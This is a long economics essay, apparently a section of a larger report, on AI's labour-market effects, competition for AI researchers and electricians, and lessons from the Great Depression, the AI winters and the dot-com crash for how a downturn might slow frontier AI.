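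The evidence on jobs is strongest for young workers, and even there it is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), put the relative decline at 13%. It also found that firms had adjusted by employing fewer young people, with little sign of a change in pay.

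Since late 2022, companies in France have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the total number of employees had not visibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and that young Canadians' employment also weakened in jobs that AI hardly affects.

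The timing makes these results hard to interpret, because ChatGPT appeared while interest rates were rising and technology companies were starting to regret hiring so many people during the pandemic. In their 2025 study, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to remove such effects by comparing exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm, and the gap remained. AI is therefore a likely cause of part of the American decline, though the Canadian result is a good reason not to attribute all of it to AI.

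If AI does reduce the demand for junior staff, their pay should eventually fall, which would give companies less reason to replace them. This effect looks weak where AI is already far cheaper. In the customer-service example, pay would have to fall by 70% before the company preferred people to AI.

### What slows companies down?

Companies can buy AI faster than they can reorganise to make good use of it. Paul David described a precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but many owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

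AI should spread faster than electric motors did, because it runs on computers and networks that companies already have. But a firm still has to put its records in order, decide who answers for the AI's mistakes, and redesign jobs around it. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that American manufacturers tended to become less productive at first after adopting AI, especially older firms, although early adopters did better later. If the customer-service company needed a year of reorganisation before it saved anything, its payback period would lengthen from 1.4 years to 2.4. A fall in wages of about 29% would lengthen it by the same amount.

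Workers can also resist automation. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have a contract that raises their pay by about 62% over six years and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Without the ban, such a large pay rise would have given ports a strong reason to automate. A strong union can therefore both raise wages and slow automation. When this happens, comparing wages and automation across industries would understate how much high wages encourage automation.

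Most AI customers do not face that kind of opposition, since only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. A softer agreement, under which a company cuts jobs only as people leave, is more common. If a fifth of the customer-service company's original staff left each year and AI took over their cases, the company would recover its $5 million in about 3.8 years. If two-fifths left each year, which is not unusual in call centres, it would take about 2.7 years. Such agreements slow automation most in jobs that people rarely leave, such as government jobs.

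Resistance can also come from outside the company. Hornbeck and Naidu mention that one of the largest cotton plantations in the Mississippi Delta experimented with tractors in the early 1930s, when jobs were scarce, but did not adopt them then because the public disapproved of the unemployment they would cause. It adopted them once the Second World War had made workers scarce.

English farm labourers went further in 1830, when they destroyed threshing machines across the south in the Captain Swing riots. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found in *Rage Against the Machines* (2020) that riots were much more likely in parishes where farmers had the machines. Farmers had bought many of them during the Napoleonic Wars, when the army took their workers, and kept them after the soldiers came home to look for jobs. Farmers in the worst-affected counties were slow to bring the machines back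 after the riots.

Both cases suggest that a recession could increase political resistance to AI just when companies have the most time to reorganise. Voters tolerate automation more easily when people who lose their jobs can find new ones. The bans on data-centre construction threatened after the November elections would not stop an office from using AI that runs elsewhere. Limits on layoffs, or rules that require a person to approve an AI's decisions, would slow deployment more directly. They would also reduce how much customers save by using AI, and so how much they are willing to pay the frontier labs.

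## Is skilled labour a limit on AI research and construction?

A shortage of skilled workers gives businesses a reason to buy AI, but it can also make AI harder to build. Frontier labs compete for a small number of experienced researchers, and data-centre developers compete for electricians. If the supply of these workers grows slowly, part of any increase in spending goes into higher pay instead of more research or data centres.

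### Why does twice the money buy less than twice the research?

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, to test whether public research spending raises scientists' and engineers' pay. Pay rose significantly when the government spent more, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who do a lot of defence work. Goolsbee explained that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of researchers responds little to pay.

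He concluded that conventional estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30% to 50% too high. If the estimate for a programme is 100 units of extra research, the true figure would be between 67 and 77. Companies that received no public money also had to pay their scientists more, which discouraged them from doing their own research.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, *ε*, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. A research payroll is the wage times the number of researchers, so:

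*number of researchers ∝ payroll^(ε / (1 + ε))*

If a whole industry doubles its research payroll, the result is:

| Elasticity of supply | More researchers | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |

The supply of skilled AI workers is more elastic over a decade than over a year, because students can choose the field and physicists can retrain. But people can learn to manage very large training runs only at companies with enough chips. A recruiter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* thought about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. Recruiters have an interest in making talent look scarce, so the figure is only a rough guide.

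### What do labs pay, and what do they get?

Pay has risen fast enough to suggest that the supply of AI researchers is inelastic. 华尔街见闻 reports that ordinary AI researchers in China expected at least 2 million yuan (about $280,000) a year in 2026, twice as much as the year before. Some doctoral interns earned more in two days than interns two years earlier had earned in a month.

The largest offers came from Meta, which began hiring for a new "superintelligence" lab in July 2025. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports offers of up to hundreds of millions of dollars. According to 虎嗅网's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic confirmed that Meta was making offers of around $100 million, but Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus that large.

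Such pay can make sense for a company with very large computing bills. A researcher who makes $10 billion of computing 1% more productive saves $100 million. If Meta paid 50 people $100 million each over four years, it would spend $1.25 billion a year, less than 1% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Universities and small labs don't have such large bills to reduce, so they cannot match the offers. 虎嗅网 also argues that companies pay partly to keep researchers away from rivals, and that pay would fall if the companies ran short of cash.

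Some companies have hired whole teams. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers without buying the company. A month earlier Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data company, and hired its founder to run the new lab. These deals give the larger company a working team within days, but they can leave a start-up's other employees with worthless share options, which may make it harder for other start-ups to recruit.

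Much of this hiring moves people between labs without adding to the total. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about twelve research and advanced-engineering staff for each one who left, according to Zeki, a data firm cited by Fortune (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring only about two for each departure. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

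The figure for Meta may be too favourable. According to a different count, quoted by 虎嗅网, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The two counts cover different jobs and possibly different months, but the second suggests that even companies offering extraordinary pay may do little more than replace the people who leave.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that frequent moves between companies interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues left behind. These moves also spread knowledge. ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pretraining at Alibaba, and according to 华尔街见闻 he helped ByteDance achieve the breakthrough behind its video model Seedance. Poaching therefore probably harms the leading labs more than the field as a whole.

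### How much do American labs depend on immigration?

About two-thirds of the elite AI researchers working in the United States took their first degree in another country. This estimate is based on figures in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which traced more than 10,000 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and defined their country of origin as the country of their first degree.

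| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Elite researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

The United States still gains far more researchers from abroad than it loses. But more Chinese researchers now stay in China, which the Carnegie Endowment attributes to better jobs there and tighter American visa rules. The sample probably exaggerates the American decline in frontier research, because labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less of their work than universities do.

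In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new petition for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, according to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025). The usual fee is $2,000 to $5,000. A federal judge voided the new fee in June 2026 after 20 states sued, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). In July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. Trump extended the order in September for another year, although the courts were still blocking it. The government has also proposed a $103,265 fee through the ordinary rule-making process, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

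Even if the government wins, the $100,000 fee would hardly deter a frontier lab. Spread over a three-year visa, it adds about 3% to the cost of a researcher who earns $1 million a year, but 22% to the cost of an engineer who earns $150,000. Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reports that the order exempts renewals and foreign citizens already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B holders. It also reports that Alphabet and other large users of the visa were expanding in India.

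Restrictions on foreign students would do more damage than fees for hiring foreign workers, though more slowly, because a lab can pay a fee but cannot easily replace a researcher who decided at 22 to study and work in China.

### Are electricians holding up data centres?

Shortages of building workers already delay construction. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis*, 81% of firms with openings for electricians had trouble filling them, the highest figure for any trade.

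| Cause of delay | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Shortage of their own or subcontractors' workers | 42% |
| Shortages or late delivery of electrical equipment | 29% |
| Owner halted or redesigned the project | 28% |
| Government approvals or inspections | 26% |
| Shortages or late delivery of other materials | 26% |

Only 28% of the firms had worked on a data centre in the past year, so most of the delays affected other buildings. The survey also records whether a firm had a delay but not how long it lasted. The association uses the results to argue for more training and visas. Still, among firms that did build data centres, the most commonly cited difficulty was the availability of workers or subcontractors.

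Data centres can often get workers by outbidding other projects. Fortune (2026) reported in February that contractors earn more from data centres than from apartments, factories or hospitals. Oxford Economics forecasts in *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) that data centres will reach only 4.5% of American construction by 2030, so the country has plenty of building workers to draw on. But the sites cluster in places such as Virginia and Texas, and an electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, so local shortages can last.

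Developers have good reason to pay construction workers more if doing so avoids delays. Suppose a data centre costs $30 billion, the building accounts for 35% of that, and labour is half the building cost. A 20% rise in wages would add about $1 billion. If computing per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, chips that have already arrived would lose about $3 billion of their value during a six-month delay.

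A recession would ease this shortage, at least if AI companies kept building. More than half the firms surveyed had already seen a project other than a data centre cancelled, postponed or scaled back in the previous six months, and 27% blamed expensive or unavailable finance. Electricians who would have wired those buildings could work on data centres instead.

### Can labs replace researchers with compute?

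A lab that cannot hire enough researchers could use more compute to run more experiments with the researchers it has. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that keeps its research output steady at the lowest cost will use *σ*% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case having more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

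Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation is:

*log(K / L) = constant + σ × log(w / r)*

Here *K* is research compute, *L* is the number of staff, *w* is their pay and *r* is the price of compute. The estimate of *σ* was 2.58, so a 10% rise in pay relative to the price of compute would lead a lab to use about 28% more compute per researcher.

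The paper's alternative model uses the number of experiments a lab can run instead of raw compute. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need some tests near the size of the best current models. The number of these tests a lab can run is its research compute divided by the compute used to train a frontier model. With this change, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that compute cannot replace researchers at all.

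The two models disagree because compute became cheaper while frontier training runs became much larger. If the price of compute halves and the frontier run grows tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Labs used much more compute per researcher as its price fell, which looks as if they were substituting compute for staff. But the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than pay, and staff still received a smaller share of research spending. If staff and experiments had been good substitutes, labs would have shifted spending towards staff.

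The difference matters more when adding researchers than when losing them. The table shows research output relative to today's if compute stays fixed, assuming that researchers and compute start out equally important. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used a standard assumption, that *σ* equals 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Half the researchers | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
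|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.73 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 yearly observations and on staff numbers that include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests experiments took a much larger share. The assumption especially weakens the second model, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. The idea behind that model is more convincing than its estimate and fits Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that the value of a method can depend on scale.

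### What changes when AI writes the code?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so a shortage of programmers matters less. If coding used to take 40% of a researcher's time and AI takes over all of it, the researcher can do about 1.7 times as much of everything else. But each researcher will then want to run more experiments, so the lab will also need about 1.7 times as much compute to give each experiment as much compute as before.

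People may still limit progress on the tasks that AI cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a large set of tasks that complement each other. As AI takes over more of them, the remaining tasks increasingly determine how fast research advances. A lab might then need fewer programmers but place even more value on people who can tell which experiments are worth running. Rising pay for Chinese interns suggests labs still want junior researchers too.

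AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the $1 million that pays one person for a year would rent about 38 chips for that year. Any chip running AI agents is unavailable for experiments. Automating research therefore replaces part of the shortage of people with a shortage of compute, and makes a lab more vulnerable to a loss of funding.

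### Would a downturn free researchers or scatter them?

During the Great Depression, inventors moved into large companies. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, used a century of American patents to compare areas the crisis hit hard with areas it hit less. Independent inventors in the worst-hit areas patented much less for many years, mostly because they lost access to finance. The decline was larger among young and inexperienced inventors and for lower-quality patents.

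Large firms patented more, and their increase was also greatest among young and inexperienced inventors. *Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, found that inventors' move into firms absorbed part of the shock and that they did not immediately leave the affected areas. If AI followed the same pattern, researchers from failed start-ups would join companies such as Google or Anthropic, and frontier AI research might lose little.

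Large firms need money to hire researchers who leave struggling start-ups. Nanda and Nicholas, in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that bank failures reduced the amount and quality of companies' innovation, especially at research firms in capital-intensive industries. Frontier AI is extremely capital-intensive. A slump that hurt only start-ups would probably concentrate talent in large firms, while one that also forced hyperscalers to cut their compute budgets would leave researchers with less compute wherever they worked.

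In China, for example, senior AI staff have recently been leaving the largest technology companies. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that fewer companies are still training their own general models and that only about a dozen can afford to spend heavily on pretraining. Some of the staff who left joined rival labs, including roughly 30 who moved from ByteDance to Tencent. Others founded specialised start-ups or went to help traditional industries use AI, which may speed up deployment but slow frontier research.

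Visa rules could disperse laid-off researchers in the United States more widely than inventors in the 1930s. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Those inventors could wait for a local company to recover, but a Chinese researcher laid off in California might have to accept an offer in Beijing.

A downturn would also make research cheaper. Much of a researcher's pay comes in shares, so it falls when share prices do, and a lab with cash could hire people it couldn't afford before. This would help well-funded labs most, since a lab whose own shares had collapsed would have to issue many more of them to keep its staff.

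Layoffs at the technology giants have so far paid for little of the AI build-out. Amazon cut about 30,000 office jobs in two rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026. At a rough guess of $300,000 a year per job, the cuts save the company $9 billion a year, or about 4% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the first round was about the company's culture rather than money or AI. He had reason to play down the financial motive, since $9 billion a year would cover the depreciation on $45 billion of servers that last five years.

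## What did earlier crashes and recessions do to innovation?

A recession lowers the opportunity cost of research. When a company moves an engineer from production to research, it gives up the goods the engineer would have made, but in a recession it could not have sold all of those goods anyway. The same applies to AI chips. If a chip earns $3 an hour from customers in a boom and $2 in a slump, using it for an experiment costs a third less in lost revenue during the slump. Economists usually trace the idea that downturns encourage innovation to Joseph Schumpeter.

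Research spending is procyclical, rising in booms and falling in recessions. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, examined American companies from 1954 to 2002. In almost every recession, either their research spending or the number of research scientists and engineers they employed grew more slowly. The exception was the early 1980s, when research kept growing at its earlier pace.

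### Why do companies cut research when it is cheapest?

Companies may cut research in a recession because they cannot borrow. Research costs money now and earns it back later, so a company whose profits have fallen needs a loan just as lenders become cautious. Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: Evidence from France*, tested this on 13,000 French companies between 1994 and 2004. Companies without credit problems invested more in research when business was bad, while those with credit problems cut it sharply in recessions and raised it by less in upturns. The difference appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets to use as collateral.

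Barlevy doubted that credit could explain the whole pattern, because companies with at least 5,000 employees did 81% of the research that American industry paid for. Research at listed companies with at least $50 million in cash followed the business cycle even more closely than research at listed companies in general, and so did research at those with a net worth of at least $150 million. Companies also tend to retrain staff and upgrade machines during slumps, even though that takes money too.

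His own explanation is that rivals learn from a new idea and eventually replace it with a better one, so the inventor has to earn most of its profit early. It would rather do so in a boom. Suppose a research project costs 90 in a slump and 100 in a boom. The resulting product earns 30 a year during a two-year slump and 60 a year after that, until a rival replaces it. At a discount rate of 10%, the project is worth:

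| Years before a rival replaces the product | Research now, in the slump | Wait two years for the boom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 41 |
| 10 | 227 | 222 |
| 20 | 369 | 340 |

A company that expects to keep its lead for twenty years does the research at once, while one that expects to keep it for three years waits. The full model in Barlevy's *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (2004) implies that this bad timing makes growth more expensive for society. In the model, the resulting loss is three times Robert Lucas's 1987 estimate of the harm business cycles do by making incomes uncertain, though Lucas's estimate was very small.

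Both explanations probably contain some truth. A company with plenty of cash may still fear losing access to credit, so Barlevy's test does not rule out the credit explanation. His theory also does not easily explain why French companies with good credit did more research in bad times. Both explanations give frontier labs reason to cut back in a downturn, since most of them need outside money and their rivals can match a new model within months.

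Research still falls less than other investment in recessions. In a June draft, Crouzet and Eberly (2026) describe it as only mildly procyclical, whereas spending on equipment and buildings is among the most volatile parts of the economy. They suggest that uncertainty may even encourage research, because experiments help companies decide what to do next. This is less reassuring for AI than for most fields, because AI experiments need so much equipment. A lab could keep all its researchers through a recession and still lack the chips to test their ideas.

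### What caused the AI winters?

AI research has had two long funding slumps, known as AI winters. Disappointment with the technology explains both better than the state of the economy does.

The first AI winter began to develop during an economic boom. In 1966 an American government committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and federal agencies largely stopped funding research on it. In 1972, before the oil shock and the recession that followed, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Britain then limited its support to a few universities.

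In 1969 the US Congress told the defence department to concentrate on research with a direct military use. The department's research agency, DARPA, ended a large speech-recognition programme in the mid-1970s after disappointing results. Tight budgets during the 1973–75 recession may have made such cuts easier, but they do not explain why AI did so badly compared with other fields.

The second AI winter is a cleaner test because it began in the middle of a long expansion, with the American economy growing every year from 1983 to 1990. In the early 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Many also bought Lisp machines, specialised computers to run them. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, once ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Expert systems proved expensive to update and failed on cases that their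 rules did not cover. Share prices crashed in October 1987, but the Lisp machine market was already failing by then.

Researchers kept making progress on small budgets. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their influential paper on training neural networks by backpropagation in 1986, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. These methods had their largest effect only in the 2010s, when researchers had far more data and computing power. In a new AI winter, researchers might therefore still develop many ideas but get results from them later, because testing ideas at scale is now the expensive step.

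The AI winters also suggest that a recession is less dangerous to AI than a widespread belief that the technology has stopped improving. Today's labs have much more revenue than their predecessors had, so a similar collapse would take a much larger disappointment. But they also spend far more, much of it on the assumption that the technology will keep improving.

### How did technology advance during the Great Depression?

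American technology advanced faster during the Great Depression than in the periods just before and after it. *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003) measures progress by multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given combination of labour and capital. Multifactor productivity grew by 1.97% a year between 1919 and 1929, 2.27% between 1929 and 1941, and 1.51% between 1941 and 1948.

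The choice of 1941 as the end year matters because productivity usually looks poor while an economy is running below capacity. John Kendrick, who compiled the data, had stopped at 1937, when 14.3% of the labour force was still out of work, and found productivity growth of only 1.6% a year. By 1941 unemployment was down to 9.9%, and the United States had done only 2.5% of its 1941–45 military spending, so wartime production had taught companies little. Field said in an interview carried by History News Network that the economy produced almost 40% more in 1941 than in 1929, with virtually no increase in working hours or private capital.

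In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) accept that productivity grew quickly in 1929–41 but dispute that the growth was a record. They adjust for workers' rising education, which Kendrick's data mostly missed. This lowers productivity growth in the period to 1.86% a year, below the 1.98% of 1948–60 and the 2.21% of 1960–73. At that rate, the same inputs would yield 25% more output after twelve years, compared with 31% on Field's figures. Either gain is large for a period that included the Depression.

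During the Great Depression, industrial research expanded while the rest of industry shrank. Companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year between 1929 and 1936, up from 66 a year in the previous decade. Manufacturers employed about 6,300 research scientists and engineers in 1929, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. DuPont's new products in this period included nylon and Teflon. Barlevy found the opposite pattern in the postwar period, with research falling during downturns.

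Other gains came from using old assets better. Railways had less capital after 1931, yet their productivity grew by 2.91% a year between 1929 and 1941, up from 1.63% in the 1920s, largely because they reorganised. Governments also built roads, which helped trucking and distribution. The value of streets and highways rose from 6.5% of the value of all privately owned buildings and equipment, including housing, in 1929 to 10.7% in 1941. Field's later article, *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, shows that manufacturing productivity grew only half as fast as in the 1920s, so progress in the 1930s depended heavily on these other industries.

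Nanda and Nicholas found less innovation, and lower-quality innovation, at companies in areas where banks had failed. They explain that progress continued nationally because enough research companies were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital. Babina and colleagues found that independent inventors did worse, though some moved into large firms.

Banks could harm their borrowers without failing. Mitchener and Richardson, in *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, found that surviving banks cut lending when frightened depositors withdrew money. These cuts accounted for about a third of the fall in bank lending between 1929 and 1932, more than twice the share they attribute to bank failures.

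The 1930s therefore give reason for optimism about companies that can fund their own research, and about the gains from making better use of existing technology. Field stresses that companies were partly drawing on unexploited ideas from the 1920s. The decade is a poor guide to how a frontier lab that must borrow billions of dollars for equipment would fare, because bank distress did the most harm to companies with large capital needs.

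### What happened to the fibre after the dot-com crash?

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across the United States. Many planned for internet traffic to double every three or four months, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, doubling every four months would have meant 512-fold growth, compared with about eightfold at the actual rate.

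Shares in communications-equipment makers fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, according to the Dallas Fed. American telecoms companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003, and venture capital investment fell from about $105 billion to about $20 billion. In *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019) found that 19 of 29 industries with large research budgets were spending less on research in 2002 than at their peak in 1998–2000. The computer and software industries each cut research spending by about 20%.

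The fibre stayed in the ground, and the price of using it collapsed. A fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures quoted by the Richmond Fed. Bankruptcy let new owners profit at prices that would have ruined the builders. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, for example, paid $250 million for a 61.5% stake in Global Crossing, which had listed more than $20 billion of assets when it failed in 2002.

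Ordinary users waited longer for the benefits. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, five and seven years after the crash began. Only about 3% of American adults had broadband at home in 2000, compared with about half in 2007. Cheap long-distance fibre helped, but the surplus could not shorten the work of building fast connections to homes and writing the services that used them.

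Some observers disputed that there was a surplus of fibre. eWeek reported a study by the consultancy TeleChoice that found 63% of the fibre routes between major American cities were at or near capacity. Much of the disagreement may have arisen because a route can be full and still have plenty of unused fibre, since each strand needs expensive equipment at both ends before it can carry data.

*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* suggests that part of the glut was mainly double counting. Telecoms companies swapped and leased capacity on each other's networks, so several could count the same route. The study found excessive entry when it included these shared miles, but not when it counted only the miles each company owned. Some companies also used swaps to report more revenue, which made demand look stronger than it was. Circular financing can mislead AI investors in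 a similar way, although labs do use the chips they rent.

### Why did new technology spread more slowly after 2008?

Anzoategui and colleagues wanted to know whether the 2008 financial crisis slowed the spread of technology as well as its invention. If *m* is the share of companies that use a technology, they define the speed of its spread as the yearly growth of:

*m / (1 − m)*

Anzoategui and colleagues studied how fast 26 production technologies, from tunnel kilns to CT scanners, spread in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 2003. They tracked the ratio of users to non-users, which grows at a constant rate in the simplest models and produces an S-shaped adoption curve. Actual technologies spread fastest when they are new, so the researchers adjusted for each technology's age before measuring the effect of the economy. When output per person was 1% below its trend, a technology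 spread about 4% more slowly.

The paper has less evidence for the crisis itself. In Britain, the average speed at which broadband access, online buying and online selling spread fell by 75% in 2008–09, then recovered to about 10% below normal. Its US evidence is the fees companies paid to license inventions from universities, which also fell markedly.

A similar two-year slowdown would delay AI's spread by about a year and a half. Suppose a quarter of businesses use AI and the ratio of users to non-users normally grows by 40% a year. Half of businesses would use AI after about 3.3 years, or after about 4.8 years if the speed of adoption fell by 75% for the first two years.

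Slower adoption may have lasting effects. In the macroeconomic model that Anzoategui and colleagues fitted to American data, it explains much of the fall in productivity during and after the crisis. The economist John Fernald points out that productivity began to weaken around 2004 or 2005, which makes the crisis a doubtful cause of the slowdown. Anzoategui and colleagues attribute the earlier weakness mainly to research becoming less effective, which is plausible but depends on their model. Three internet technologies are also limited evidence of how fast other technologies spread.

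They do not claim that every recession does this. In their American data, technology spread most slowly during the deep recession of 1981–82, yet productivity suffered no lasting harm. The government and central bank stimulated the economy aggressively, and it recovered quickly. After 2008, interest rates were already near zero and households were paying off debts, so demand stayed weak for years. The length of a slump may therefore matter more than its depth.

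These results seem to conflict with the evidence that American employers reorganised routine office work during the same recession. Both can be true if companies in a slump adopt equipment they already understand but postpone technology they would have to learn. Barlevy makes a similar distinction between installing a widely available machine and developing something new. By late 2026, AI assistants for office work were arguably familiar, while AI agents that run a whole process were new to most companies.

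AI research did well after the crisis. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and in 2012 researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. That breakthrough needed so little money that a credit squeeze could hardly have stopped it. A comparable advance at the frontier today would probably need far more computing power.

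### Does a crash clear the way for wide use?

Carlota Perez offers the most optimistic account of crashes in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides the period since 1771 into five technological revolutions, each with two halves. In the first half, installation, investors spend heavily on a new technology and build more infrastructure than customers need. A crash then ruins many of the investors. In the second half, deployment, established businesses use the cheap infrastructure to spread the technology through the economy, usually under new regulations.

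British railways fit the pattern of wide use following a crash well. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the network grew from roughly 2,000 miles to 6,000 in about the same period, and traffic kept growing for decades. The internet fits less well. Home broadband and online video spread after the dot-com crash, but about half of American adults were already online in 2000. The 1929 crash fits even less well, because wide use of cars and electricity had begun long before. By then, Americans owned more than 20 million cars, and about two-thirds of their homes had electricity.

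A crash can make infrastructure cheaper, but a technology does not seem to need a crash of its own to spread. Most American adults owned a smartphone by 2013, six years after the first iPhone, and smartphone investment had not collapsed beforehand.

The larger problem is that Perez studied only technologies that succeeded. American utilities ordered many nuclear reactors until the mid-1970s, then cancelled more than 100 of them as construction costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. The reactors they had finished kept running, but no second wave of building followed. Lisp machines disappeared altogether. If ten technologies crash and five recover, a historian who looks only at those five will conclude that recovery always follows. Perez's theory therefore explains how a useful technology can survive a crash, but investors in 2026 cannot use it to predict whether AI would.

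### Where does the comparison with AI break down?

A railway line or fibre-optic cable can sit unused for years and still be useful when customers arrive. Fibre can even become more useful with age, because new equipment at each end lets the same cable carry much more data. AI chips lose their value faster. If computing per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, a chip that sits unused for five years is worth about 19% of its original price. Suppose a company spends $65 on servers and $35 on buildings that last 25 years, then leaves everything idle for five years. The servers would then be worth about $12 and the buildings about $28. The next owner would mainly inherit buildings and a grid connection, which are valuable if either is scarce but can't be used to train a model until somebody buys new chips.

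Owners would probably keep most of their chips running after an AI crash, so computing could be very cheap for a few years. University researchers and small companies would benefit, but they would have to act much faster than the companies that built their businesses on surplus fibre.

The companies paying for the build-out are also different. Global Crossing had to repay its loans from the traffic on its own network, so when prices collapsed it had no other income to fall back on. Some neoclouds are in a similar position, which helps explain why investors sold their bonds so heavily in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet and Microsoft look more like DuPont in the 1930s, since they can pay for research out of profits from other products.

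A company that can afford to keep investing may still cut back. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. Meta was still very profitable, but it cut more than 20,000 jobs over the following months. In October 2022 it planned capital expenditure of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023, but it ended up spending about $28 billion.

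## How long could a downturn delay frontier AI?

Meta cut its building plans for about a year after its shares fell in 2022, then raised spending again. A similar pause in 2027 would affect a much larger industry, but that industry has already installed far more compute. The delay to AI would depend on how much and for how long the hyperscalers cut their purchases, and on what the labs could do with existing machines.

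This rough estimate of the delay caused by lower spending uses Vanguard's totals for hyperscaler capital expenditure. It assumes that all the money buys compute, that each year's purchases run for six years, and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before. On the analysts' consensus path, the companies spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 and about $1.15 trillion in each of 2028 and 2029. The table sets their compute at the end of 2026 to 1.

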